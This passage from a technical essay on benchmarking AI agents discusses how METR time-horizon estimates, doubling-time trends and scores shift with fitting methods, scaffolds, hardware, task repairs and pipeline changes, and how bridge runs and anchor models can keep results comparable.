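The fit penalizes a failure more heavily when the curve gave the agent a higher chance of success. A failure at a predicted 99.9 percent chance of success counts ten times as much as one at 50 percent ($\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$, compared with $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$). Agents do occasionally fail very easy tasks, and fitting those failures flattens the curve, so it overestimates success on hard tasks. Removing the easy failures allowed a steeper curve, and the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled from about 1 hour and 10 minutes.

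The next table shows how far other choices move the estimate for Opus 4.6.

| Method | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Same steepness $b$ for every model | About 8 h 20 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 h 20 min |

The evidence best supports using one value of $b$ for every model. Barry tested each method by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it from the rest. The shared value predicted best, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that it beats separate values on nearly every measure. A separate $b$ for each model apparently captures mostly noise.

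The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from excluding RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Opus 4.6 passed three of them every time, while Opus 4.5 passed those three half the time or less. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally good at optimisation problems like these, so memorisation is not the most likely explanation. The drop mainly shows how much a few long tasks can change the estimate.

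To correct for errors in human times, Barry added extra random errors of several sizes, watched how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. Random errors matter for the longest tasks because the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates. But the extrapolation is shaky, because adding about as much error as the data already contained increased the horizon by anywhere from 0 to 150 percent.

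All four alternative estimates are below the standard 12 hours, so that figure is probably too high. The lowest is 1.2 doublings below the standard fit, or about five months of progress at METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days. Barry still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these methods, since the suite has only about 230 tasks to cover the range from one second to 30 hours.

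When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. A ladder's builder can adopt a similar rule and report only a lower bound once an agent passes more than half of the tasks on the second-highest rung.

### Can such wide intervals separate agents?

Critics argued in April 2026 that METR's confidence intervals were too wide to be very useful. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet is plainly better. METR's chart also cut off the top of the interval for Opus 4.6, which hid how uncertain that estimate was. The critics attributed the wide intervals to a lack of long tasks. Opus 4.6 passed 98 percent of its runs on the 82 tasks that take a person up to four minutes, but this barely helps estimate its horizon, since it also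 passed 94 percent on tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour. They urged METR to spend money on tasks of 16 hours to five days.

METR staff agreed that there were too few long tasks and that METR could present the uncertainty better. One of them accepted that the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was too long for the suite to measure accurately. But they said money was not the only obstacle. Getting human times for the existing tasks had already taken several researcher-years, and most jobs that take a person more than 16 hours aren't self-contained. METR had helped build MirrorCode partly to provide longer tasks, and models had begun to saturate it before it was finished.

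METR's staff point out that most of the uncertainty behind the wide intervals comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite, and that every model faces the same tasks. If the suite is unusually easy, every model's horizon will be overestimated, but the order of the models will hardly change.

Suppose agent A passes 20 of 40 tasks, and agent B passes the same 20 and eight more. Their separate 95 percent intervals, about 35 to 65 percent and 56 to 84 percent, overlap. But if the agents were equally good, each of the eight tasks on which they differ would be equally likely to favor either one. All eight would favor the same agent only once in 128 times, so the difference is quite convincing.

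METR calculates each model's interval separately, so its chart can't show this. To compare two agents, an evaluator should draw a random sample of tasks, estimate both agents' horizons from it, record the ratio of the first horizon to the second, and repeat. If the ratio is above one in at least 97.5 percent of the samples, the first agent is better on tasks of this kind. The critics are still right about the absolute numbers, and the suite still can't distinguish two agents that both pass nearly every task.

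### How fast the time horizon has doubled

To measure a trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth. METR also tried fitting linear and hyperbolic curves to the horizons of models released up to March 2025, but exponential growth fit much better.

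In March 2025, METR reported a doubling time of about seven months. METR revised its estimates in January 2026, when it introduced the Time Horizon 1.1 suite:

| Suite | Models released | Doubling time | 95 percent interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1 | 2019 onwards | 196 days | 162 to 223 | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1 | 2023 onwards | 165 days | 129 to 211 | 4.6 times |
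| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2023 onwards | 131 days | 107 to 161 | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1 | 2024 onwards | 109 days | Not given | 10 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2024 onwards | 89 days | Not given | 17 times |

Changing the suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55 and 11 percent. Lowering the early points and raising the later ones made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It also changed the software that runs the tests, but found that this accounts for only a small share of the difference.

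The starting date matters even more. With the same suite, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2023 cuts the doubling time from 131 days to 89. Recent models may really have improved faster, but the shorter period also has fewer models, so one unusually strong or weak model affects the estimate more.

The newer suite, which Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026, has longer tasks and a reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Comparing this with the 131 days for models since 2023 or the 89 days for models since 2024 can't show whether growth has sped up or slowed down, because the suites differ, and the previous change of suite alone moved the doubling time by more than 20 days. The figure does support the broader claim that time horizons have recently grown roughly tenfold a year. Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that capabilities are "getting harder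 to measure".

Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may not keep rising with the time humans need beyond 30 hours as it does below that. If 100-hour tasks are hardly harder for an agent than 40-hour tasks, a small improvement in the agent will produce a large jump in its horizon. Something similar happened for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rose with length.

To detect this, an evaluator can plot each agent's time horizon alongside its fitted ability, the $\theta$ from item response theory, which isn't measured in hours. On METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that the two plots have almost exactly the same shape after rescaling. If horizons on a new ladder rise sharply while ability grows at its usual pace, the apparent acceleration comes from the ratings of the rungs.

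### When to believe a change of slope

Claims that progress has sped up need much more data than claims that it is happening. Suppose a builder wants to tell a doubling time of seven months from one of 4.3 months. Those are 1.7 and 2.8 doublings per year, a difference of 1.1. Suppose also that models scatter around the trend by half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4, which is realistic when each horizon has an error of a third of a doubling. If the evaluator tests $n$ evenly spaced models in each of two periods lasting $T$ years, the standard error of the difference in slope is

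$\dfrac{0.5}{T}\sqrt{\dfrac{24(n-1)}{n(n+1)}}$

The difference has to be about 2.8 times this error for the evaluator to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Waiting is far more effective than adding models. With two two-year periods, eight models in each are just enough, but with one-year periods the evaluator needs almost 40 in each, which is more than will ever be tested on most ladders.

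These numbers apply when the evaluator chooses the date of the change before seeing the plot, for instance because a new training method appeared then. An evaluator who puts the break where the plotted line seems to bend will find convincing changes in pure noise, and so needs even more data. METR's intervals for doubling times don't account for this either, because its bootstrap resamples tasks and runs but not models.

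Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures of AI ability and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML. WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, so Epoch AI could not conclude much from the lack of acceleration there.

It can also be clear that progress has sped up but unclear by how much. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The interval rules out a constant rate, but the increase could be anywhere from about 30% to a tripling, and those two extremes would give very different forecasts for the next two years.

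The ladder also has to be tall enough. In the example with two two-year periods, the horizon doubles about nine times over the four years, which takes ten rungs if each is twice as large as the last. Every model needs at least two rungs above its horizon and two below, so the ladder needs about 14 rungs, or 112 tasks at eight per rung.

The chemical plant ladder has eight rungs, from 1 unit to 128. It can measure horizons properly between 4 and 32 units, a range of three doublings. At one doubling every 4.3 months, agents would cross that range in about 13 months. This is long enough for a rough estimate of the rate of progress, but much too short to show whether the rate has changed. To detect a change, a builder has to add larger plants before agents exceed the current range, and run older agents on some of the new rungs while those agents are still available.

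## Comparing runs when the pipeline has changed

A trend compares runs from different months or years, and over that time evaluators usually change more than the model. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, for the flagship models of seven companies from 2024 to 2026. Only about a third of the results on agent tests were comparable with those of the same company's previous flagship, meaning that both cards used the same test, version, subset of tasks and scaffold. The share of fair comparisons is probably lower, since two results can meet all four conditions and still differ in token budget, time limit or hardware. The difference between an old score and a new one therefore includes the effects of any other changes to the pipeline, as well as the change of model.

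### What can change, and in which direction

| What changed | Usual effect on the later score |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | Up or down, depending on the model |
| Prompts | Up, if someone rewrote them after reading failed runs |
| Tools | Up, unless the model handles the new tools badly |
| Context window | Up with a larger window |
| Token or time budget | Up with a larger budget, mainly on high rungs |
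| Hardware | Up with faster machines, if runs have a time limit or the score depends on speed |
| Task fixes | Up when a fix removes an impossible requirement, down when it closes a loophole |
| Grader | Down if it becomes stricter, up if it stops rejecting good work |
| Human direction | Up |
| Code or notes from a lower rung | Up, unless they contain a bad design |

Most of these changes raise later scores because people tend to change a pipeline after watching it fail, so an uncorrected trend is more likely to overstate progress than understate it. The size of the effect is harder to guess, and for scaffold changes even the direction is uncertain.

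### Scaffolds help some models and hinder others

The public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0 has results for the same models in several scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that in the Terminus 2 scaffold, GPT-5 scored 35.2 percent, GPT-5.2 scored 54.0 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7. But scores also varied by scaffold. GPT-5 ranged from 33.9 percent in Mini-SWE-Agent to 49.6 in Codex CLI, and GPT-5.3-Codex reached 78.4 in SageAgent. Comparing GPT-5 in Codex CLI with GPT-5.2 in Terminus 2 would show a gain of 4.4 points, but the gain within Terminus 2 was 18.8.

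Changing the scaffold can also reverse the order of two models. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran six models on ten multi-part jobs, such as building a board game, in three scaffolds: its own, Anthropic's development kit and OpenAI's development kit. The table shows the average scores of four of the models.

| Model | AgencyBench scaffold | Claude Agent SDK | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
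| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

GPT-5.2 leads Opus 4.5 by 6.6 points in the AgencyBench scaffold and trails it by 17.8 points in Anthropic's. The evidence for what Li and colleagues call a home-field advantage comes almost entirely from Opus 4.5, because GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's scaffold, too small a difference to be meaningful on ten jobs.

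In a similar test, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage for these commercial scaffolds over METR's own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, reads the result and repeats. In Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, other copies rate the proposals, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7 percent of bootstrap samples, which is close to chance. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5 percent of them. METR also raised Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million in case it needed more, but the time horizon barely changed.

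Some commenters on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post about METR's measurements, believe that GPT models do better in Codex than elsewhere. METR's result for GPT-5 is evidence against this. METR thinks GPT-5-Codex, a version specialised for coding, might use Codex much better, but doubts that the improvement over GPT-5 would exceed a factor of two. A twofold improvement would still equal more than four months of progress at METR's estimated rate.

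The two tests of Opus 4.5 may disagree because AgencyBench has a simulated user, who tells the agent which requirements it has missed and why, while METR's tasks have no user. Companies design scaffolds like Claude Code for people who check in on the work. At the end of many runs in Codex, GPT-5 wrote a short report and offered further help, although there was no user to reply. Commercial scaffolds may therefore help mainly when a user gives the agent feedback, but neither test isolated this effect. The results may also differ because METR's scaffolds are better than the one in AgencyBench.

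Since the effect varies so much, an evaluator can't measure it once and apply the same correction everywhere. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that with Qwen3.8-27B, the scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent on one set of tasks, probably because of a cap on the length of a single response. Claude Code's responses also hit a cap, but Claude Code then prompted the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a harder set of 45 tasks, OpenCode passed 27 tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20. With the same model on the original set, these two scaffolds were less than two points apart.

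### Context windows, machines and people

A difference in context window can change scores by as much as the gap between two leading models. *EdgeBench* compares Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with context windows of 200,000 and one million tokens. The larger window added 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after 12, even though the agent could keep notes in files either way. In EdgeBench's main results, Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 2.9 points, but Opus mostly ran with the million-token window and GPT-5.5 with about a quarter of that. The lead is therefore too small to attribute to the model. Subtracting 4.4 points from the Opus score wouldn't show that GPT-5.5 is better, because the window comparison covers only 42 of the full set's 134 tasks.

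Hardware matters most when the grader measures speed. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents eight hours to speed up each of 32 scientific programs. One agent's version of GROMACS, a molecular simulator, was 2.12 times as fast as the original with four threads but only 0.71 times as fast with one. An agent's version of Palabos, a fluid simulator, took 1.5 seconds with four threads but 11 minutes with the default setting, which counted all 192 processors on the host machine. The same code could therefore score very well on one machine and time out on a larger one.

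A report can easily omit how much people directed the agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues discuss a run in which Google's agents built an operating system from scratch. Google disclosed that the prompt had grown to many thousands of lines, but not how many attempts it took to write or how specific its instructions were. Rabanser and colleagues argue that without those details, nobody can tell whether the result reflects a better model or more work on the prompt. They add that the scaffold, which had specialised roles and an agent to catch cheating, may have been tailored to this one task. An evaluator can make such a run interpretable by publishing the prompt, the number of earlier attempts, the hours people spent on them, and every message a person sent during the run.

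### Two theorems, 11 days and 24 days

In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that $x^n + y^n = z^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. The following month, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce it.

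The wall-clock times, 11 days for Fermat and 24 days for the classification, come from two companies with different agents, methods and people. They depend on how many agents worked at once, how much the staff helped and how much existing computer-checked mathematics each team could use. So the gap of 1.1 doublings ($\log_2(24/11) \approx 1.1$) doesn't show that the two results are neighbouring rungs.

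Page counts give a very different distance. The human proof of the classification runs to about 15,000 pages, while the two papers that completed the proof of Fermat's theorem in 1995 fill about 130. This puts the classification nearly seven doublings higher. That comparison is unfair too, because the 1995 papers depend on much earlier work. Each result is strong evidence of what its team's system can do, but to place both theorems on one ladder, a single team would have to attempt both with the same agents, budget and starting library.

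### When the tasks change as well

Task repairs don't affect all agents equally. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and ran 19 agents on both the old and new versions. The typical relationship was

$\text{new score} = 2.1 + 1.04 \times \text{old score}$

so an agent that had scored 60 percent would be expected to score 64.5. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code did more than seven points better than the line predicts and rose three places. The two weakest agents scored lower than before. A probable reason is that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard ones, which weak agents rarely solve in any condition. If newer models are stronger, repairs like these will make progress look faster.

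Tasks can also change when nobody edits them. About 12 of the 28 had become faulty because something outside the test, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the test's release. Models tested after such a change no longer had a fair chance at the affected task, so comparing them with earlier models on the unrepaired ladder understates progress.

Version 1.1 of Accelerate Bench shows how large the combined effect can be. Liu and colleagues rewrote the statements of all 32 tasks, fixed faults in the checks and timing, and moved the test to another platform. They also moved two models, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from their own companies' scaffolds to Claude Code, and lowered the reasoning effort of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 from the maximum to "high". The score is the average share of running time that the agent saves, counting an incorrect program as zero. Scores rose for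 all ten models tested on both versions, by an average of 13 points. The table shows five of these models.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.3 | 47.2 | +6.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.1 | 39.7 | +11.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2 | 33.9 | +7.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 19.0 | 42.5 | +23.5 |
| Hy3 | 9.8 | 25.5 | +15.7 |

Kimi K3 more than doubled its score at a lower effort setting, and went from ninth to third among the ten. Repeated runs of one agent typically differed by only 1 to 4 points, so chance can't explain much of this. The new statements specify what the timer covers, how the reward works and what would disqualify a program, which is a plausible reason for the rise. But the platform and checks also changed, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. A company that released a new model between the two versions could have reported a large improvement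 even if the model was no better. Liu and colleagues sensibly refuse to combine scores from different versions.

MirrorCode's rules have changed since the original paper, in ways that affect scores in opposite directions. For the paper, Epoch AI ran all 25 programs, used all six languages for the Small and Medium ones, and set no time limit. Attempts had a budget of one billion tokens, except on Large programs. The current leaderboard leaves out the Small programs, which lowers the average, and gives every attempt ten billion tokens, which probably raises it. It also stops runs after seven days, so it would have cut off the 19-day run from launch. Calculating the net effect would require testing one model under both sets of rules.

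Even an unchanged test can give different results on a new host. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes how the AI platform Hugging Face ran six open models on Google's Physical-Engineering's Last Exam. The team used its own infrastructure and scaffolds not built for the exam, and parts of the setup broke. A task in such a test can be a whole project with several running applications, and the grader may need a separate container and an AI judge. A problem with any of these parts can make a capable agent fail for reasons unrelated to engineering.

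When METR tried the commercial scaffolds, its scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR had to score those runs again. Errors like this make early results from a new setup more likely to be too low than too high. The evaluator should read the records of any task on which a model does much worse than in the old setup.

### Code and notes from a lower rung

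An agent that has written a simulator for 16 units of a chemical plant could start the next rung, a 32-unit simulator, from an empty folder or from its existing program. Suppose an engineer would need 80 hours to write the 32-unit simulator from scratch but only 30 hours to extend a working 16-unit one. Starting from the old code then makes the rung easier by about 1.4 doublings of engineer time ($\log_2(80/30) \approx 1.4$). If only the newer model gets the code, its measured improvement over the older model includes those 1.4 doublings.

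A test can legitimately let an agent start from existing work, as most engineering does. In AgencyBench, each job has up to five tasks, deliberately designed so that each builds on the results of the last. But completing the fifth task shows that the agent can extend its own program four times, which is different from writing the finished program in one go.

Old work can also hold an agent back. If an agent on a higher rung had started from the badly designed early version of Nguyen's program, it would have inherited that version's problem. Giving a new model the old model's notes might therefore make the new model look worse than it is.

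Carry-over between runs is often accidental. A scaffold may keep a memory folder, or an evaluator may add a line to the prompt after seeing a failure on a lower rung. The safest default is to build a fresh container from a stored image for every run and to use one prompt for the whole ladder. An evaluator who also wants to measure cumulative work can run a separate series in which each model starts with only the code it wrote on lower rungs, and report the hours and tokens used on those rungs.

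### Separating the model from the pipeline

A bridge run pairs an old model with a new pipeline, or a new model with an old pipeline. Suppose an evaluator tests two models released a year apart and measures the plant size at which each succeeds half the time. The table gives this size in doublings, so 3 means $2^3 = 8$ units and 6 means 64.

| | Old pipeline | New pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3 | 4 |
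| New model | 5 | 6 |

Without bridge runs, the evaluator has only the old model's result in the old pipeline (3) and the new model's result in the new pipeline (6), and would report three doublings in a year, or one every four months. The two bridge runs show that the new model adds two doublings in either pipeline (from 3 to 5 in the old one and from 4 to 6 in the new one), and that the new pipeline adds one doubling with either model. The models therefore improved by one doubling every six months.

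The split isn't always so clean. Suppose the new model reaches only 4 in the old pipeline, perhaps because the old context window is too small for it, and the other results stay the same. If the evaluator changes the model first and then the pipeline, the model adds one doubling (3 to 4) and the pipeline adds two (4 to 6). If the pipeline changes first, it adds one (3 to 4) and the model adds two (4 to 6). Both calculations are correct. The extra doubling appears only when the new model and the new pipeline work together:

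$6 - 4 - 4 + 3 = 1$

Averaging the two orders gives 1.5 doublings each, but that is only a convention for dividing a joint effect. Publishing all four numbers is better, because someone deciding whether to replace the model in an up-to-date pipeline needs the two-doubling figure, while someone extending a trend from the old pipeline needs the one-doubling figure.

METR's move to its Time Horizon 1.1 suite provides a real example. METR replaced Vivaria, its own software for running tests, with Inspect, a widely used open-source framework from AISI, and changed the set of tasks at the same time. METR measured OpenAI's o3 in all four combinations:

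| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Inspect | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

The time horizon rose by 0.34 doublings, from 94 minutes to 119. If the software changes first, the horizon falls by 0.27 doublings, then rises by 0.61 when the tasks change. If the tasks change first, it rises by 0.30, then by another 0.04 when the software changes. METR's view that the software change mattered little holds for o3 on the new tasks, but the software made a noticeable difference on the old tasks, and a paired comparison found that o3's scores were lower under Inspect by a statistically significant amount.

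One bridge model is not enough to correct for a pipeline change. METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. The five changes average a loss of 0.1 doublings but range from a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 0.4. Some of this spread is chance, but an evaluator who had bridged with GPT-4o alone would have corrected every other model's time horizon by 0.6 doublings, or about 80 days of progress at METR's estimated rate.

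The joint effect is also harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines four uncertain numbers. If each has an independent error of a third of a doubling, the joint effect has an error of two thirds of a doubling, so a measured joint effect of one doubling could easily be chance. Using the same tasks in all four combinations reduces the error. For each bridge, the evaluator should use rungs on both sides of the model's expected limit.

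Testing every combination of changes would take far too many runs. Ten changes, each either made or not made, give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible pipelines. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares whole scaffolds and acknowledges that the result can't show which of the scaffolds' rules made the difference. It recommends follow-up experiments that vary one component, or only the time limit, with everything else fixed. For a ladder, it is usually enough to measure the combined effect of all the changes and then isolate the one or two that people most want to know about.

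An evaluator who has kept the old submissions can apply a new grader to them without running the agents again. Liu and colleagues graded 173 stored programs twice more without calling any model. Regrading changed an agent's overall score by about 1.5 points, and ten programs passed once and failed once. An evaluator can compare an old and a new grader the same way, by applying both to identical work, but this can't show what the agent would have written if it had known the new rules.

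### Is a frozen scaffold fair to new models?

Results would gradually lose their meaning if the pipeline were frozen forever, even though freezing it would make bridge runs unnecessary. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) describes an AI system that searched for improvements to a scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using the model GPT-5.6 Luna. It found that the standard scaffold always waited a fixed time after typing a command, even if the command had already finished. These waits used a quarter to a third of the time budget, and about a fifth of the runs ended in a timeout. The improved scaffold continues as soon as the terminal is ready. A fixed wait takes a larger share of the time when the model is fast, so keeping the old scaffold would hold back fast new models most.

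Any single scaffold used for all models since 2019 would suit some of them badly. METR first developed Triframe for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The current scaffold would need major changes to the way it calls tools to work with GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

But upgrading also creates a bias if the evaluator spends a month tuning the scaffold for each new model and never returns to the old ones. Some of the measured progress will then come from the evaluator's tuning. The evaluator may also tune the scaffold to the ladder's particular tasks, which would raise scores on those tasks without improving performance on others.

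The best solution is to keep two series of runs. One uses a fixed pipeline to measure how much the models have improved under the same conditions. The other uses the best pipeline available at each date to measure what people could achieve with AI at the time. Whenever the evaluator upgrades the pipeline in the second series, they should also run at least two older models in the new one. They should tune on practice tasks outside the ladder and spend the same number of hours on each model. If the results of the two series diverge widely, the fixed pipeline has become a poor test of new models. The evaluator should then start a new fixed series and run some of the same models in both the old and new fixed pipelines, so that their results can be compared.

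### Keeping a ladder comparable for years

An anchor is a model that the evaluator runs again after every change to the pipeline. Because the model stays the same, any change in its score beyond chance comes from the pipeline. Open-weight models make the best anchors because anyone can download and keep their files. The evaluator should also store the software that runs them and its settings. Two or three anchors of different strength are better than one, because a change can affect models differently and an anchor that passes or fails everything is useless.

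On tasks with a continuous score, evaluators also need to freeze the reference values. Dong and colleagues recommend giving each task a dated baseline and reference solution that stay fixed within a version. Otherwise, replacing a weak reference with a stronger one will lower every later score.

Readers should be able to tell from a version name which results can be compared. METR lists Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1 separately and publishes its data and analysis code. Epoch AI calls its leaderboard configuration "MirrorCode (ML, +Private, 2L)", meaning Medium and Large programs, including the private ones, in two languages each. This is a good system, but the name omits the token and time limits, which also changed. A fuller name for the example ladder might be "Plants 2.1, scaffold 3, 60 million tokens, eight hours".

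The change log should give the date of each change, the reason, the tasks it affects, the expected direction and the result of the bridge runs. METR's announcement of its 1.1 suite covers much of this. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Of the updates, 27 changed only the task's definition, 13 only its human time, and 13 both. Ghosh (2026) points out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that outsiders find it harder to check an evaluation whose methods, code and data are private. If the tasks have to stay secret, the evaluator can still publish the log.

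The version should also include the rules for replacing failed runs, which the evaluator should write before seeing any results. Suppose an agent passes half its runs, and the evaluator repeats a fifth of its genuine failures once because they look suspicious. Half of the repeats will pass, so the reported success rate will rise from 50 to 55 percent, although the agent is no better. Accelerate Bench sensibly replaces a run if the infrastructure or the model's provider stops it before it gives a valid result, and counts the new result whatever it is. It counts wrong answers, timeouts and programs that run out of memory as failures. Liu and colleagues say they will release every run, including the replaced ones.

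The rules should also cover runs that a provider's safety system stops. This happened to Claude Opus 5.5 on three of the 32 Accelerate Bench tasks. Anthropic's own software would have passed the flagged requests to another Claude model, but the evaluators' setup prevented that. Counting the three runs as failures gives a score of 59.4, and leaving them out gives 65.6. Either choice is defensible if it applies to every model and every version of the pipeline, but changing the rule between versions would make the model appear to improve or decline by about six points.

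Companies eventually withdraw models that evaluators still need. METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models for the 1.1 suite, partly because some were no longer available. Others would have needed a different scaffold or were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. METR ran o1-preview and a version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software before they became unavailable. When a company announces a withdrawal, the evaluator should likewise run the model on every new rung near its limit while it is still available, and keep all its submissions for later regrading.

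If a model is no longer available, evaluators can keep its old estimate and mark it clearly. METR did this with GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This is only mildly reassuring, because both trends used the same estimates for those three models. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell sharply on the new suite, and the older models' estimates might have fallen too.

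Another option is to link the withdrawn model to new ones through a model that ran in both pipelines. Suppose the old pipeline puts model A at 3 doublings and model B at 5, and the new pipeline puts B at 6 and model C at 7.5. B is then 2 doublings above A, and C is 1.5 above B, so C is 3.5 above A. Comparing A's old result directly with C's new one would give 4.5. This method is valid only if the new pipeline would have helped A as much as it helped B, which nobody can check once A has been withdrawn. Each further link adds error, so an evaluator who expects to lose a model should choose the model that will replace it as a link while both are still available.

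## What ladder results predict about other scientific work

With anchors, bridge runs and stable versions, a ladder can show how fast agents are improving at the kind of problem it contains. Such results are weaker evidence for the wider claims people usually quote them to support, such as how soon agents will do research. A chemical plant simulator task has an exact specification and a grader that returns results within minutes. The engineers who run a real plant also have to decide what is worth simulating, and they may wait months for the result of a trial.

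Even if agents do worse at other work, a ladder may predict how fast they will improve at it. Suppose agents can do 16-hour tasks on the ladder but only 2-hour tasks in some other kind of work, and both figures double every four months. The other work is three doublings behind, so it stays a year behind. In general, if agents can do tasks $g$ times as long on the ladder and both doubling times are $d$, the delay is $d \log_2 g$. But if the other work doubles only every eight months, then after two years agents will do 1,024-hour tasks on the ladder and 16-hour tasks elsewhere, and the delay will have grown to two years. A forecaster can measure a constant delay once and correct for it, but if the delay grows, the ladder's trend is a poor forecast for the other work.

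### Why a gap is likely

Ladder builders choose problems that a computer can grade, and AI companies train their models on similar problems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. Newsroom America reports that this training has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The method is harder to apply when success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

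A fast grader also helps the agent during the run by letting it test more attempts. In EdgeBench's gravitational-wave task, GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions in 12 hours. A researcher with four greenhouse compartments and crops that take half a year to grow gets about eight results a year.

METR's data showed almost no effect from how easy a task was to check. But every task in that data had an automatic grader, so detecting a gap between ladder results and other scientific work requires tests that differ more from a ladder.

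### Scientific work that a computer can still grade

Terminal-Bench-Science applies the same kind of grading to other scientific work. Researchers at Stanford University and the team behind Terminal-Bench released version 0.1 in August 2026, with 70 tasks that working scientists drew from their own research. The tasks include simulation, image reconstruction, sensor calibration and theorem proving. Each model attempted every task three times. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 30.0 percent, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 22.4 percent and Claude Fable 5 with 21.4 percent. The comparison did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

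Scientists proposed 920 tasks, and reviewers accepted only those that leading systems could not already solve easily, so the 30 percent score doesn't show what share of scientific computing agents can do. A random sample of the same scientists' work would probably have given a higher score.

The differences between models are more informative. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10.5 percent on specialist work, and Opus 5 scored nearly three times as much in the same scaffold. This may overstate the improvement. If the reviewers used models like Opus 4.8 to decide which tasks were too easy, they removed tasks that Opus 4.8 could do and kept some that only Opus 5 could.

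Terminal-Bench-Science also leaves some of the hardest parts of research to people. Its designers want agents to carry out long technical workflows so that scientists can spend more time defining questions, forming hypotheses and interpreting results. A high score would therefore show that a ladder's trend extends to specialised technical work, but not that it extends to those activities.

AGENT4SCI requires more initiative from agents. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents the best published machine-learning model for a scientific problem and told them to improve it. The 20 benchmarks cover 11 fields, from forecasting carbon in forests to designing RNA. Each run had eight H200 GPUs for 12 hours. At least one of the four agents beat the published result on every benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved the results by an average of 10.4 percent.

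Two benchmarks account for more than half of that average. Opus 4.6 improved a model of power grids by 64.4 percent and a set of Mars image tasks by 46.4 percent. On the other 18 benchmarks, its average gain was about 5.4 percent:

$\dfrac{20 \times 10.4 - 64.4 - 46.4}{18} \approx 5.4$

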